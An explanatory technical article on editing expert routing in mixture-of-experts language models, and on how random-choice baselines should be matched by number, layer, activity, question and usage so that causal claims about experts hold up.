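# Random-choice baselines and off-target measurement for discrete edits inside neural networks

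## What is a discrete edit, and why does it need a comparison?

A language model is a neural network that reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Each token passes through a stack of layers as a hidden state, a list of numbers that every layer updates. Most of this arithmetic is continuous, so a small change in the input makes a small change in the output. Some networks also contain all-or-nothing choices, where the computation selects a few items from a fixed set and leaves the rest unused. The most common example is the mixture-of-experts model, whose layers hold many small sub-networks and send each token through only a few of them. A discrete edit changes such a choice by forcing an item in, shutting one out or swapping one for another, without changing the network's trained weights.

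Edits of this kind need no retraining. Researchers have used them to make models refuse harmful requests more often, keep to a supplied document, or stop sooner once they have solved a problem. Papers that report such results often also claim that the chosen experts are responsible for the behaviour. To support that claim, researchers need to know what happens when they make the same edit to experts that nobody singled out.

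### Inside a mixture-of-experts layer

In an ordinary transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, each layer contains a feed-forward block that processes every token. A mixture-of-experts layer has N smaller feed-forward blocks in its place, the experts. A router, usually a single matrix of learned weights W, multiplies the token's hidden state h and gives one score per expert. The layer runs only the k experts with the highest scores (top-k routing) and adds up their outputs, each multiplied by a gate weight. Wang, Fayyaz and Peng (2026), in *Routes of Reasoning*, write the layer in a form that, with small changes of notation, looks like this:

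$$z = W h, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{z_j}}, \qquad T = \text{the } k \text{ experts with the largest } p_i$$

$$g_i = \frac{p_i}{\sum_{j \in T} p_j}, \qquad y = \sum_{i \in T} g_i\,E_i(h) \;+\; \sum_{s} E_s(h)$$

The softmax in the first line turns the raw scores z into positive numbers that sum to one. Dividing each selected expert's number by the total for the selected experts gives the gate weights g, which also sum to one. The last sum covers shared experts, which some models add. These process every token and the router does not score them, so editing the router does not turn them off.

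Models differ in how they score and weight experts, and in how many they run. *RouterInterp* (2026) describes a version that uses the softmax values directly as weights, without the second division. In *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026) note that GLM-4.5-Air replaces the softmax with a sigmoid, which maps each score to between 0 and 1 independently of the others. Mixtral-8x7B runs 2 of 8 experts per layer. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which many expert-editing studies use, runs 8 of 128 in each of its 48 layers. Cohere's Command A+ also runs 8 of 128 and adds one shared expert, according to *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026).

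For example, a toy layer might have four experts, A, B, C and D, with k = 2 and no shared expert. For one token, the softmax gives them 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. The layer selects A and B, with gate weights 0.50/0.80 = 0.625 and 0.30/0.80 = 0.375. Real experts return vectors, but in this example each returns a single number: 2 for A, 10 for B, 15 for C and −4 for D. The layer's output is 0.625 × 2 + 0.375 × 10 = 5. C and D never run, so the values they would have returned don't affect the output.

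### Codes and routes

Like a set of experts, a codebook is a menu, in this case a fixed list of learned vectors called codes. In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) insert codebooks into existing models and fine-tune the models to work with this restriction. When a hidden state (in their models, the output of an attention head or a feed-forward block) reaches the codebook, the network compares it with every code by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors' directions match, regardless of length. The network then replaces the hidden state with the sum of the k most similar codes, without gate weights. With k = 1, a single code replaces the whole output. To make an edit, a researcher swaps the selected code for a different one and recomputes the rest of the pass. Tamkin and his co-authors did this to test what their codes do.

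A route is the set of experts that a token passes through in one layer, or the sequence of such sets across layers. In *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026) edit the route at one token and one layer. They replace the k selected experts with another set of k, recompute the gate weights and run the rest of the forward pass. The toy layer has only six possible routes, but a single layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B has about 1.4 trillion, so a search for a better route has to rely on a sample.

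### Forcing an expert in or out

Several later papers borrow their edit rule from SteerMoE, the method that Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation*, introduced. It starts from the logarithm of the softmax values, $s_i = \log p_i$. Raw scores have different ranges in different models and even in different layers, and the logarithm of the softmax puts them on one scale, so that a fixed margin ε (0.01, say) means the same everywhere. The rule then overwrites the score of each chosen expert e:

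$$\text{force in: } s_e \leftarrow \max_j s_j + \varepsilon \qquad\qquad \text{shut out: } s_e \leftarrow \min_j s_j - \varepsilon$$

The layer then runs as usual, applying the softmax to the altered scores, reselecting the top k and computing new gate weights.

In the toy layer, the scores for A, B, C and D are −0.69, −1.20, −1.90 and −3.00. Shutting out B lowers its score to −3.01, just under D's. The layer then selects A and C, with gate weights 0.50/0.65 = 0.77 and 0.15/0.65 = 0.23. The output is (0.50 × 2 + 0.15 × 15)/0.65 = 5. Forcing in D raises its score to −0.68, just over A's. The layer then selects D and A with nearly equal weights, and the output falls to about −1.

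Forcing in D also pushed out B, which the researcher had not touched, and gave D just over half of the total weight, although the router had rated it at 5%. In general, a forced expert has the top score, so its gate weight is at least 1/k. If several experts are forced, they tie and get equal weights. Fayyaz and colleagues call the modification minimal because the other selected experts still contribute. That is fair compared with giving one expert the entire output, but the change is large for a token that would never have gone to D.

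Shutting out C, however, does nothing to this token, since C was not going to run. The share of tokens on which an edit changes the computation is its exposure. For an expert shut out of a layer, exposure is at first the share of tokens that would have selected it there. For a forced expert, it is nearly every token. Fayyaz and colleagues prefer to shut experts out for related reasons: the router can still choose among the rest, and training that spreads the load across experts has left the model with substitutes. On Qwen3, they found that it took far fewer edited experts to damage the text's fluency when experts were forced in than when they were shut out.

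Wang and colleagues state that the rule works only if the researcher forces in at most k experts per layer and leaves at least k experts available. In Mixtral, which has 8 experts and k = 2, shutting out seven would leave only one available, so the router would still have to select one of the seven.

Other papers vary the method. *Depth-Aware Sensitivity Analysis of Mixture-of-Experts Models via Magnitude-Based Expert Masking* (2026) sets the masked experts' scores to a large negative number, then checks that these experts were never selected, a simple test that any such study could run. It also tries subtracting only 2 or 5 from the score, which makes selection less likely without ruling it out. *Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026) raises the scores of chosen experts by a multiple of the spread of scores in the layer, so the router's own ranking still has some influence. *Geometric Routing Enables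 Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) shifts the token's position in routing space towards the target expert instead of editing individual scores.

Bandarkar and colleagues lower an unwanted expert's score only to the layer's minimum, arguing that a very large negative score in a softmax router would flatten the differences between the remaining experts. That cannot happen with the formula above, because the ratio of two surviving gate weights is $e^{z_i - z_j}$, which does not depend on the removed expert's score. The removed score does matter in routers that skip the second division, where shutting B out of the toy layer would unintentionally raise A's weight from 0.50 to 0.67.

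### Removing an output while the route stays fixed

A different operation leaves the selection alone and deletes what the expert adds. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (Lu, Modarressi and colleagues, 2026) defines an expert's contribution as the layer's output minus the output with that expert suppressed, under the route the token actually took. Suppression does not add a replacement expert or rescale the remaining gate weights. Setting an expert's weights to zero has nearly the same effect within the layer, because the router still selects the expert and assigns it gate weight.

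In the toy layer, B's contribution is 0.375 × 10 = 3.75, and removing it leaves 1.25. Next to the edits to the router:

| Operation | Experts that run | Gate weights | Layer output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A, B | 0.625, 0.375 | 5.0 |
| Remove B's output, route fixed | A | 0.625 | 1.25 |
| Shut out B, select again | A, C | 0.77, 0.23 | 5.0 |
| Shut out C, select again | A, B | 0.625, 0.375 | 5.0 |
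| Force in D, select again | D, A | 0.50, 0.50 | −1.0 |

B supplied three quarters of the output, yet the layer gives the same output when B is shut out, because C takes B's place and A gains weight. Removing B with the route fixed measures how much of the sum came from B, while shutting B out measures what the layer does after C replaces B and the weights change. Neither measurement can substitute for the other. Shutting B out can also change the output by more than B contributed. If C had returned −15, the output would have fallen from 5 to −1.9, a drop of 6.9, which is nearly twice B's contribution. Part of that drop would come from C's output, so it would be wrong to attribute all of it to B.

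Lu and colleagues describe their quantities as conditional on fixed routing in the edited layer. Either operation changes the hidden state that later layers receive, so those layers may select different experts unless the researcher freezes their routes too. A comparison between target and random experts therefore has to use the same operation on both. Otherwise, a difference in results could come from the operation rather than the choice of experts.

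### How researchers pick the target

Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144 experts, and an edit needs a shortlist. The SteerMoE shortlist comes from counting. Fayyaz and colleagues assemble pairs of texts that differ in one behaviour, run them through the model and record which experts each token selects. For expert i they compute the risk difference, a term from medical statistics:

$$\Delta_i = \frac{A_i^{(1)}}{N^{(1)}} - \frac{A_i^{(2)}}{N^{(2)}}$$

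A is the number of tokens routed to the expert and N is the total number of tokens, each counted separately for texts showing the first behaviour and texts showing the second. An expert selected for 300 of 1,000 tokens in safe replies and 120 of 1,000 in unsafe ones scores 0.18. To promote the first behaviour, the researcher makes the model use the experts with the most positive scores and blocks those with the most negative.

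The score is a difference rather than a ratio because ratios are unreliable at low counts. A ratio of 50 selections to 1 looks enormous but may be noise, while 50,000 to 10,000 is a smaller ratio but a solid pattern. However, a risk difference can never exceed the larger of the two rates, so an expert that the model rarely selects cannot score high, however closely it tracks the behaviour. The shortlist therefore favours experts that the model selects often.

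Wang and colleagues use a similar measure, the selection rate during one kind of reasoning step minus the rate over the whole dataset. Bandarkar and colleagues ask the same factual question in many languages and look for experts that get more weight when the model answers correctly than when it fails. *What Gets Activated* (2026) changes an expert's routing score by one unit and measures how much the model's output changes, rather than counting selections. This is already an intervention, but it registers any kind of change in the output, and the paper notes that changes to the top one or two experts have the largest effects because those experts carry most of the weight.

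A risk difference is an association. It measures how much more often an expert is active when a behaviour is present, and many other things can be present along with that behaviour. In SteerMoE's safety pairs, for example, the unsafe text is a harmful reply from a dataset, while the safe text is a stock refusal from a short list, several of which open with "I'm sorry" or similar. An expert that handles apologetic phrasing would score just as well on these pairs as one that has to do with recognising harm. Fayyaz and colleagues show that the token "Sorry" activates 45 of the 50 top-ranked safe experts in Qwen3. They read this as a sign that the experts are interpretable, and it may be, but it would fit equally well if the experts only handled apologetic phrasing.

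An association can also be reliable and still mislead about what an edit will do. Wang and colleagues found experts associated with reflection, the sentences in which a reasoning model doubts and rechecks its work. This association was among the most stable they measured, and experts selected on one dataset could be used to identify reflective passages in others. Yet shutting out these experts to shorten the reasoning made it 5% longer on 100 mathematics problems. Shutting out experts associated with planning made it 22% shorter, even though planning seems indispensable. They conclude that associations can guide useful edits but do not by themselves establish what an expert controls.

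*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) makes this point testable. A usage statistic can justify a choice of experts only if, among the experts active on a token, a higher value predicts a larger change in the model's prediction when the researcher removes that expert. Such conditions may not usually hold. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* describes a preregistered causal test of apparent specialisation in Command A+, and according to its subtitle, the modularity "mostly dissolves".

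### What an improvement leaves open

Suppose a researcher ranks experts by risk difference, edits those at the top of the list, and the behaviour improves. Those experts may be responsible, or the improvement may have come simply from disturbing the network. Models can be very sensitive to changes in routing. When *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) kept eight experts active but chose them uniformly at random, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 1,667%. Keeping the right experts but discarding their gate weights raised it by only 49.7%.

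Disturbing a model usually makes it worse, but not always. When Bandarkar and colleagues disabled random sets of at most 25 of the 5,760 experts in GLM-4.5-Air, the model correctly answered 3.9% of the cases it had previously failed. Rerunning the unedited model changes about 1 to 2% of answers. A targeted edit that corrected 4% of errors would therefore have done about as well as a random one. For this reason, *Seeing but Not Thinking* includes a random-choice baseline, which applies the same edit to an equal number of randomly chosen experts.

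Edits that each touch one expert can also differ in how much they change the output. In the toy layer, forcing in D moved the output by 6, while shutting out B did not change it. Experts differ in how often the model uses them, how much gate weight they receive and how large their outputs are, so a shortlist that favours frequently used experts will tend to disturb the output more than a random draw from the same layer. If any large enough disturbance would change the behaviour, as may happen with a habit of refusing, the targeted edit can have more effect than the random one even if nothing about it is specific to that behaviour.

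The remaining possibility is that the researcher tried many edits and reported the best. If 33 edits had no true effect and their measured effects were normally distributed around zero, the best would be expected to be about two standard deviations above zero. For each token of a correct solution, Yoon and colleagues compared 33 routes, the model's own and 32 sampled alternatives, and scored each by the probability it gave to the actual next token. On the hardest tokens, at the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, that probability averaged 40.2% for the model's own route and 60.6% for the best of the 33. The better routes exist, but the researchers used the answer to find them, and part of the 20-point gap comes from picking the highest of 33 scores. They also found that retraining only the last router changed results on mathematics competitions, which is better evidence that the router could have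 chosen better routes without seeing the answer.

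## What does each kind of random alternative test?

The same targeted edit can stand out against one pool of random alternatives but not another, so the choice of pool matters. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), for example, tests circuits, which are subsets of a network's internal connections that supposedly carry out a task. To check whether a circuit needs a given connection, the paper compares the effect of removing it with the effect of removing a random connection, drawn from a version of the circuit enlarged with extra connections. For experts, researchers have five main options for the pool, listed here from the loosest comparison to the strictest.

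| Pool | What stays equal | Explanation it excludes | Explanation it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any expert in the network | The operation | Any edit of this kind changes the behaviour | The target contains more experts |
| Sets of equal size | Operation, number | Losing that many experts is enough | The target sits in more sensitive layers |
| Sets with the same number in each layer | Operation, number, depth | Disturbing those layers is enough | The random experts hardly ever run on the tested tokens |
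| Experts active on the same token | Operation, layer, being in use | Removing any working expert there is enough | The target has more gate weight or a larger output, or helps with every input |
| Sets found for a different question | Operation, search method | The experts serve questions of this kind in general | The other sets hardly run on this question, or the target tracks its topic |

### Any expert, or a set of equal size

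The loosest baseline applies the same operation to another expert, chosen at random from anywhere in the network. If shutting out any expert at all made a model refuse more often, this baseline would show it. But most edits involve many experts, and damage grows with their number, so a single random expert is a poor comparison for an edit that targets twenty. *From Observation to Intervention* measured this growth in OLMoE, a small open model that runs 8 of 64 experts in each of its 16 layers. At the last layer, removing the two active experts with the most gate weight raised the loss, the model's average penalty for poor next-token predictions, by 0.155 nats (units of natural logarithm). Removing seven raised it by 0.431 nats.

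Wang and colleagues compared their chosen sets of experts with random sets of the same size, for example shutting out 200 planning experts versus 200 random ones, across four models and four benchmarks. The chosen sets, all of which suppress planning, shortened the output in all 16 settings, by a median of 30.4%. The random sets lengthened it in 14 of the 16 and often lowered accuracy. This is about as clear a result as an equal-size baseline can give, because the random edits changed output length in the opposite direction. If shutting out planning experts merely disturbed the model more than shutting out random ones, one would expect the output to grow even longer.

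An equal-size random baseline is less informative when both edits push the same way. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* shut out six families of 16 experts in Command A+, each associated with a language or a skill. To pass, a family's removal had to do more damage in its own area than the mean of about ten random sets of 16 plus two standard deviations. Five of the six families passed, including the Chinese family, whose removal raised the loss on Chinese text by 0.63 nats against a threshold of 0.42. Removing it also raised the loss on English text by 0.37 nats. The comparison with random sets showed that these experts matter, but it did not test whether they matter only for Chinese. Only the Arabic family both beat the random sets and clearly spared the other areas under the study's stricter statistical rule.

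### The same number in each layer

Layers differ greatly in how much damage they tolerate. In the OLMoE experiment, removing seven of the eight active experts raised the loss by less than 0.083 nats at every tested layer from 0 to 9. Removing only two at the last layer raised it by about twice that amount. Removing a target in the last layer could therefore raise the loss more than removing random sets from the whole network, even if the target were no different from the rest of its layer.

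In *MASCing*, te Lintelo, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran both a whole-network and a layer-matched comparison on the same edit. Their method computes a mask, a table with one number for each expert in each layer, and adds it to the router's scores while the model reads the prompt. A positive number makes the router more likely to select that expert, a negative number makes it less likely, and zero leaves the score unchanged. For the whole-network control, they scattered the non-zero numbers at random over all experts in all layers. For the layer-matched control, they shuffled the numbers only within each layer. Both permutations preserve the number of steered experts and the exact values, so the total push on the router's scores stays about the same.

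They repeated each permutation three times, on two models and three target behaviours: resisting multi-turn attempts to draw out harmful answers, complying with requests for adult content, and declining to take political positions. The table gives the percentage of test cases in which the model showed the target behaviour.

| Behaviour and model | No mask | Original mask | Permuted across the network | Permuted within layers |
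|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withstanding attacks, Phi-3.5-MoE | 57.6 | 80.8 | 51.6 | 56.3 |
| Withstanding attacks, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 47.2 | 89.2 | 41.1 | 45.7 |
| Adult content, Phi-3.5-MoE | 61.2 | 93.0 | 52.1 | 57.6 |
| Adult content, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 33.2 | 67.1 | 25.4 | 32.5 |
| No political position, Phi-3.5-MoE | 34.3 | 78.1 | 33.8 | 58.9 |
| No political position, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 20.2 | 84.3 | 19.4 | 27.6 |

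For the first two behaviours, both permutations do slightly worse than no mask, which is good evidence that the choice of experts matters. In the political results on Phi-3.5-MoE, however, the mask permuted within layers keeps 24.6 points of the original mask's 43.8-point gain, or 56%. Te Lintelo and colleagues conclude that the depth of the edit accounts for part of the effect. If they had run only the whole-network permutation, they would have attributed 44 points to the choice of experts, but the layer-matched comparison supports only 19. On Qwen3 the two estimates are closer, at 65 and 57 points.

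The Phi result may also reflect overlap between the permuted and original masks. Phi-3.5-MoE has 16 experts per layer and Qwen3 has 128, so a permuted expert number is more likely on Phi to match an expert that the original mask steered. The control would then contain part of the target, and 19 points would be an underestimate. A permutation that avoided the original experts could distinguish between these explanations.

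In the same table, Phi's compliance with adult-content requests was 31.8 points higher with the original mask than with no edit, and 40.9 points higher than with the whole-network permutation. The second difference is larger because the permuted masks lowered compliance by about 9 points. Some of that drop may come from incoherent replies, which the study counts as failures. When random edits lower compliance, specificity (the difference between target and control) can be larger than the improvement over the unedited model, so a paper should report both.

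A layer-matched baseline can also be too easy to beat. *UniPool* (2026) replaced the router's choices with uniformly random ones, one layer at a time, in the deeper half of each of three models. Average accuracy over five tasks fell by only 1.0 to 1.6 points. If randomly routing every token through a layer lowers accuracy so little, excluding a few random experts in that layer will usually have next to no effect, and almost any target with a measurable effect will stand out from the baseline.

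### An expert active on the same token

Random experts have so little effect partly because most of them are idle on any given token. A stricter control draws only from the experts that the router selected for that token.

Lu and colleagues used this control to study how models recall facts. They gave the model a prompt such as "Virginia State Route 33 is located in" and measured how much higher it scored the true next word, Virginia, than a false one, Milan. They then added noise to the representation of the subject, which reduced this difference. Next, they restored a single expert's contribution from the run without noise and measured how much of the difference came back. They used 128 facts to choose the layer and the expert, and 128 others to test them.

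In Qwen3, the chosen expert in layer 44 restored 0.463 points of the score difference on average, 0.400 more than randomly chosen experts that were active on the same prompt in the same layer. Among all the active experts, it ranked first on 53 of the 115 facts where the comparison was possible. So the effect is real and fairly specific, but another active expert restored more on the other 62 facts.

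In Mixtral, the chosen expert in layer 19 restored 0.099, but the other active expert restored more, giving a specificity of −0.175. Without that comparison, 0.099 would also have looked like a success. Drawing the random alternative from all seven other experts in the layer would probably have hidden the problem. Restoring the whole layer restored 0.457, so if the experts' effects roughly add up, the other seven account for the remaining 0.358. That is only about 0.05 each, because most are idle on most prompts, and the chosen expert would have appeared about twice as effective as the average alternative.

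The same paper compares pairs of experts against a wider and a narrower pool of random alternatives. Restoring both experts that Mixtral had selected beat restoring random pairs from all eight experts by 0.303. In the 58 cases where the clean and noisy runs selected the same two experts, 15 of the 27 possible alternative pairs contain neither of them, so restoring those pairs cannot change anything. In the other 70 cases, Lu and colleagues could build alternative pairs entirely from experts that had run in at least one of the two runs, and the selected pair still beat those by 0.176. The narrower pool may not account for the whole drop, because the two figures cover different sets of cases.

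Comparing active experts with each other can also make an apparent ranking disappear. *From Observation to Intervention* tested four statistics that researchers use to decide which experts matter: how often the model selects an expert, its average routing weight when selected, the average size of its output and how much its activity varies. At each of 200 token positions, it removed the active expert that ranked highest on each statistic and, separately, the one that ranked lowest. It repeated this at five layers in each of three models, giving 60 combinations of statistic, layer and model. After correction for the number of tests, removing the high-ranked expert did not reliably do more harm than removing the low-ranked one in any combination. The only ranking that passed used the routing weight on the specific token, and it passed only at the last layer of OLMoE.

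Two experts active on the same token can still differ in gate weight and output size, so the researcher has to match these separately. The chosen expert may also help with almost any input, and testing for this requires changing the question as well as the expert.

### How the cross-lingual study finds its experts

Bandarkar and colleagues wanted to find the experts that a model needs for one particular fact. They used questions that the model answers correctly in some languages and incorrectly in others. For example, it may answer a question correctly in Romanian but not in Bengali. They tested GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3-30B-A3B on 783 questions from three datasets, which cover 12, 31 and 42 languages, and kept 482 questions for GLM and 419 for Qwen3.

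For every question and language, they averaged each expert's gate weight over all tokens of the prompt and the answer. They then subtracted the expert's average for that language, so that an expert with high weight on Bengali in general, for example, would not stand out. They used a Mann–Whitney test, which compares two groups by rank, to check whether the expert tended to get more weight in the languages with correct answers than in those with wrong ones. An expert passed if its p-value was at most 0.05.

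At that threshold, testing roughly 4,500 experts would produce about 225 false finds for every question, even if none of the experts had anything to do with the fact. The study tested 4,500 rather than all 6,000 because it left out the first and last layers, where routing depends heavily on the language itself. A typical final set has only 20 or so experts, far fewer than the expected false finds, because Bandarkar and colleagues also required the median gate weight to differ between the two groups of languages by more than 0.01 in GLM or 0.005 in Qwen3. This is demanding, since the average share among 128 experts is only 0.0078. They also capped each set at 25 experts. Raising the cap made little difference on the questions where they tried it.

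The test can also miss experts. If a model answers correctly in just one of 12 languages, the smallest possible p-value is 1/12, or 0.083, which is too high for any expert to pass. This may help explain why the method found experts for only 134 of GLM's 202 questions in the 12-language dataset, but for all 122 in the 42-language one.

A further filter excluded experts that the model uses for many questions. It blacklisted any expert that was among the top 1% by weight for more than 5% of a dataset's questions, which removed about 5% of all experts. An expert used this widely probably does something other than supply one fact. Without the filter, the method could select experts that help read questions or formulate short answers, and disabling them would destroy the target fact along with many others.

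Bandarkar and colleagues then blocked all the experts found for a question, an average of 20.4 in GLM and 16.7 in Qwen3, and asked the question again in every language. GLM lost 48.0% of its 3,789 correct answers and Qwen3 lost 35.5% of its 2,536. The paper's summary figure of over 40% holds for the two models combined, but not for Qwen3 alone. For 69 of 381 questions, GLM could no longer answer correctly in any language. Forcing the model to use the experts did not help it answer in the languages where it had failed, so the experts seem necessary but not sufficient for these answers.

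The study shut out each set as a whole, so the result applies to the set, not to each member. Some of the 20 members may be false positives that contributed nothing, and the experiment cannot show which ones.

### Experts found for a different question

The study ran two baselines. One shut out the same number of experts, chosen at random from the layers that the method had searched. The other, question shuffling, asked one question while shutting out the experts found for another. The table shows the percentage of correct answers that became wrong (lost) and of wrong answers that became correct (gained).

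| Experts shut out | GLM: lost | GLM: gained | Qwen3: lost | Qwen3: gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found for this question | 48.0 | 3.9 | 35.5 | 3.4 |
| Found for another question | 7.3 | 3.8 | 7.4 | 3.7 |
| Random set of equal size | 5.0 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 3.2 |

In every row, 3 to 4% of wrong answers turn right, so the gains barely depend on which experts the researchers remove. Removing random sets of experts turns only a slightly larger share of correct answers wrong.

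Question shuffling is a harder test than random experts because its alternatives come from the same search as the target set. Random experts differ from the target in many ways: they haven't been screened, they may include blacklisted experts, and they need not be in the layers where the method finds most of its experts. With shuffling, the researchers keep the same sets and change only which question each set is paired with. They use each set only once, so across a dataset the sizes, layers and general behavior of the sets are the same in both conditions. If the method tended to pick experts for factual questions in general, the shuffled sets would do almost as much damage as the correctly paired ones.

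Replacing the random baseline with the shuffled one lowers specificity only from 43.0 to 40.7 points in GLM and from 31.1 to 28.1 in Qwen3, so most of the effect depends on pairing each question with its own experts. This comparison is the strongest evidence in the study.

However, the low shuffled rate is partly a result of the blacklist. In informal trials, a looser blacklist raised the losses from both the correctly paired and the shuffled sets, while a stricter one reduced the correctly paired losses more than the shuffled ones. Bandarkar and colleagues chose a setting in between. That is reasonable for finding experts for single facts, but they measured the 7% after removing the general-purpose experts, so it is not evidence that the model generally handles facts separately from the rest of its processing.

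Question shuffling is also looser than the previous control in that it does not require the alternative experts to be active. The experts found for a question have, almost by construction, a large gate weight on that question in the languages where the model succeeds. Experts found for another question may hardly run on this one, in which case excluding them would do little whatever their role. Ruling this out would require a third baseline, made up of experts that the model used just as heavily on the same question but that failed the test, and the study does not report one. Shuffling also does not separate a fact from its topic. Most randomly paired questions concern different subjects, so an expert for stone tools in general could be mistaken for an expert for the species that first made them. Pairing questions about the same subject would test this better.

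*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) shows how much inactivity can contribute to such a result. It generated descriptions of what individual OLMoE experts do, wrote matching prompts, and measured each expert's contribution to the word it should promote. The control prompts were written for other experts in the same layer. The tested experts contributed almost nothing on these prompts, but the router had not selected them in 80% of cases. Those cases confirm that the description predicts when the expert runs, but only the remaining 20% can show whether its effect on the output is also specific.

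Lu and colleagues avoided this difficulty by using the same layer-44 expert in Qwen3 but restoring the contribution it had made for a different fact. The correct contribution restored 0.463 points and the swapped one −0.032. Since both edits used the same expert at the same position, the difference must come from what the expert had computed for each fact.

The same idea applies to behaviours. Wang and colleagues used one selection method to find experts for several kinds of reasoning step, then shut out each group in turn. Shutting out the planning experts shortened the output, as described earlier, but shutting out the experts for restating earlier results lengthened it by 1%, and shutting out the experts for calculation lengthened it by 52%. So shutting out a group of experts doesn't necessarily shorten the output just because the group is associated with some kind of reasoning.

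### When random edits already move the outcome

All of these comparisons can mislead if the model is already close to changing its output. In *Prune to Probe*, Qi and Jiang (2026) therefore discard cases in which random edits have a large effect. They edit individual coordinates inside feed-forward blocks in models without experts, but the same rule would work for experts.

Their aim is to decide whether a reasoning model that has stated an answer can stop there. They measure the stop margin h, which is the model's score for the token that ends its reasoning minus the highest score of any other token. At zero or above, the model is ready to stop. In Qwen3-8B, they temporarily set 256 coordinates to zero, 32 in each of the last eight layers, having selected coordinates that keep the model reasoning after it has an answer. They do the same with two random sets that match the target in number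 at each layer. With B for the unedited model, T for the target and 1 and 2 for the random sets, their two quantities are:

$$c = \min(h_T - h_1,\; h_T - h_2) \qquad\qquad d = \max(|h_1 - h_B|,\; |h_2 - h_B|)$$

Here, c is the target's lead over the stronger random edit, and d is the largest shift that either random edit caused, regardless of direction. For mathematics problems, the model may stop early based on this test only if c is at least 6 and d is at most 0.75.

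Two invented cases show why the cap on d matters:

| State of the model | h_B | h_T | h_1 | h_2 | Target minus random mean | c | d | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | −10 | −2 | −9.8 | −10.3 | 8.05 | 7.8 | 0.3 | Stop |
| Unsteady | −10 | 1 | −5.5 | −14 | 10.75 | 6.5 | 4.5 | Continue |

In the unsteady case, the random edits moved the margin by 4.5 in one direction and by 4 in the other. These shifts nearly cancel in the mean, so subtracting it barely corrects for them and makes this case look like the stronger result. A large response to the target in such a state might only reflect a sensitivity to any disturbance. Using the stronger random edit instead of the mean helps a little, but c still passes its threshold, and only the cap rejects the case.

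The cap also makes c easier to interpret. If neither random edit moved the margin by more than 0.75, c can differ from the target's raw effect, $h_T - h_B$, by at most 0.75. Every accepted case therefore has a raw effect of at least 5.25, and the result no longer depends much on which random sets were drawn.

The right value for the cap depends on the model. On the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, three of the rule's stops gave a wrong answer where the model would otherwise have got it right. In all three, c was between 8.4 and 9.4, well over the threshold, and d was between 0.47 and 0.56, which the original cap allowed. After seeing these failures, Qi and Jiang lowered the cap to 0.4375 and tested it on 256 new problems, where all 54 stops that relied on the test were correct. The test still detects only whether an answer is settled, not whether it is right. On multiple-choice questions, c distinguished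 correct answers from incorrect ones no better than chance.

In a study of experts, the equivalent would be to set aside the answers that random sets of experts already change, such as the 5% of correct answers that GLM lost under random edits in the cross-lingual study. The result would then apply only to answers that survive random edits. The researchers would also have to use only the random edits to decide which answers to exclude, before looking at what the targeted edit did.

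## Why must the random alternative be used as often as the target?

A random expert may have no effect in a test because, like most experts, it does not run on the tested tokens. If the target runs often and the random alternative rarely does, the difference between their effects reflects both how often each expert runs and what it does when it runs.

### Usage times effect per use

Suppose a researcher shuts out expert e while the model reads n tokens, and let $d_t$ be the resulting change in the loss on token t. Tokens that would not have gone to e contribute nothing, so the average effect is a product of two factors:

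$$D_e = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} d_t = u_e\, m_e$$

Here $u_e$ is the expert's usage, the share of tokens for which the router selects it, and $m_e$ is its effect per use, the mean of $d_t$ over those tokens. The difference between a target T and a control C then splits into two parts:

$$D_T - D_C = (u_T - u_C)\,m_C \;+\; u_T\,(m_T - m_C)$$

The part on the left comes from the difference in usage and would remain even if both experts had the same effect per use. An invented example shows how far it can mislead:

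| Expert shut out | Usage | Effect per use (nats) | Average effect (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 20% | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| Random expert | 2% | 0.20 | 0.004 |
| Random expert with the target's usage | 20% | 0.08 | 0.016 |

Compared with the rarely used expert, the target looks two and a half times as important, although each use of it matters only a quarter as much. Its higher usage adds 0.036 nats to the difference, and its smaller effect per use subtracts 0.030. Compared with the expert used equally often, the target is less important.

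For a set of experts, exposure also depends on how often the same token uses more than one of them. In a layer that runs 8 of 128 experts per token, shutting out ten random experts removes 0.63 selections per token on average, but it affects only about half of the tokens, because some lose two or three experts and others lose none.

Forcing in a rarely used expert changes the selection on more tokens than forcing in a frequently used one, the reverse of what happens when experts are shut out. If the router had already selected the expert, the edit only raises its gate weight; otherwise, the expert displaces another. Forcing in a target with 40% usage therefore changes the selection on 60% of tokens, while forcing in a random expert with 5% usage changes it on 95%. So a random control without matched usage tends to change the selection on too few tokens when the edit shuts experts out and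 on too many when it forces them in. If a model stays fluent with the target forced in but breaks down with a random expert, it may only be reacting to the larger number of changed tokens.

The product formula is exact only if an edit on one token does not affect other tokens. But attention (the part of a transformer that lets each token draw on earlier ones) carries changes forward, so an expert that runs once in a prompt can alter predictions several tokens later. For short prompts, it helps to measure both the share of tokens on which the expert runs and the share of prompts in which it runs at all.

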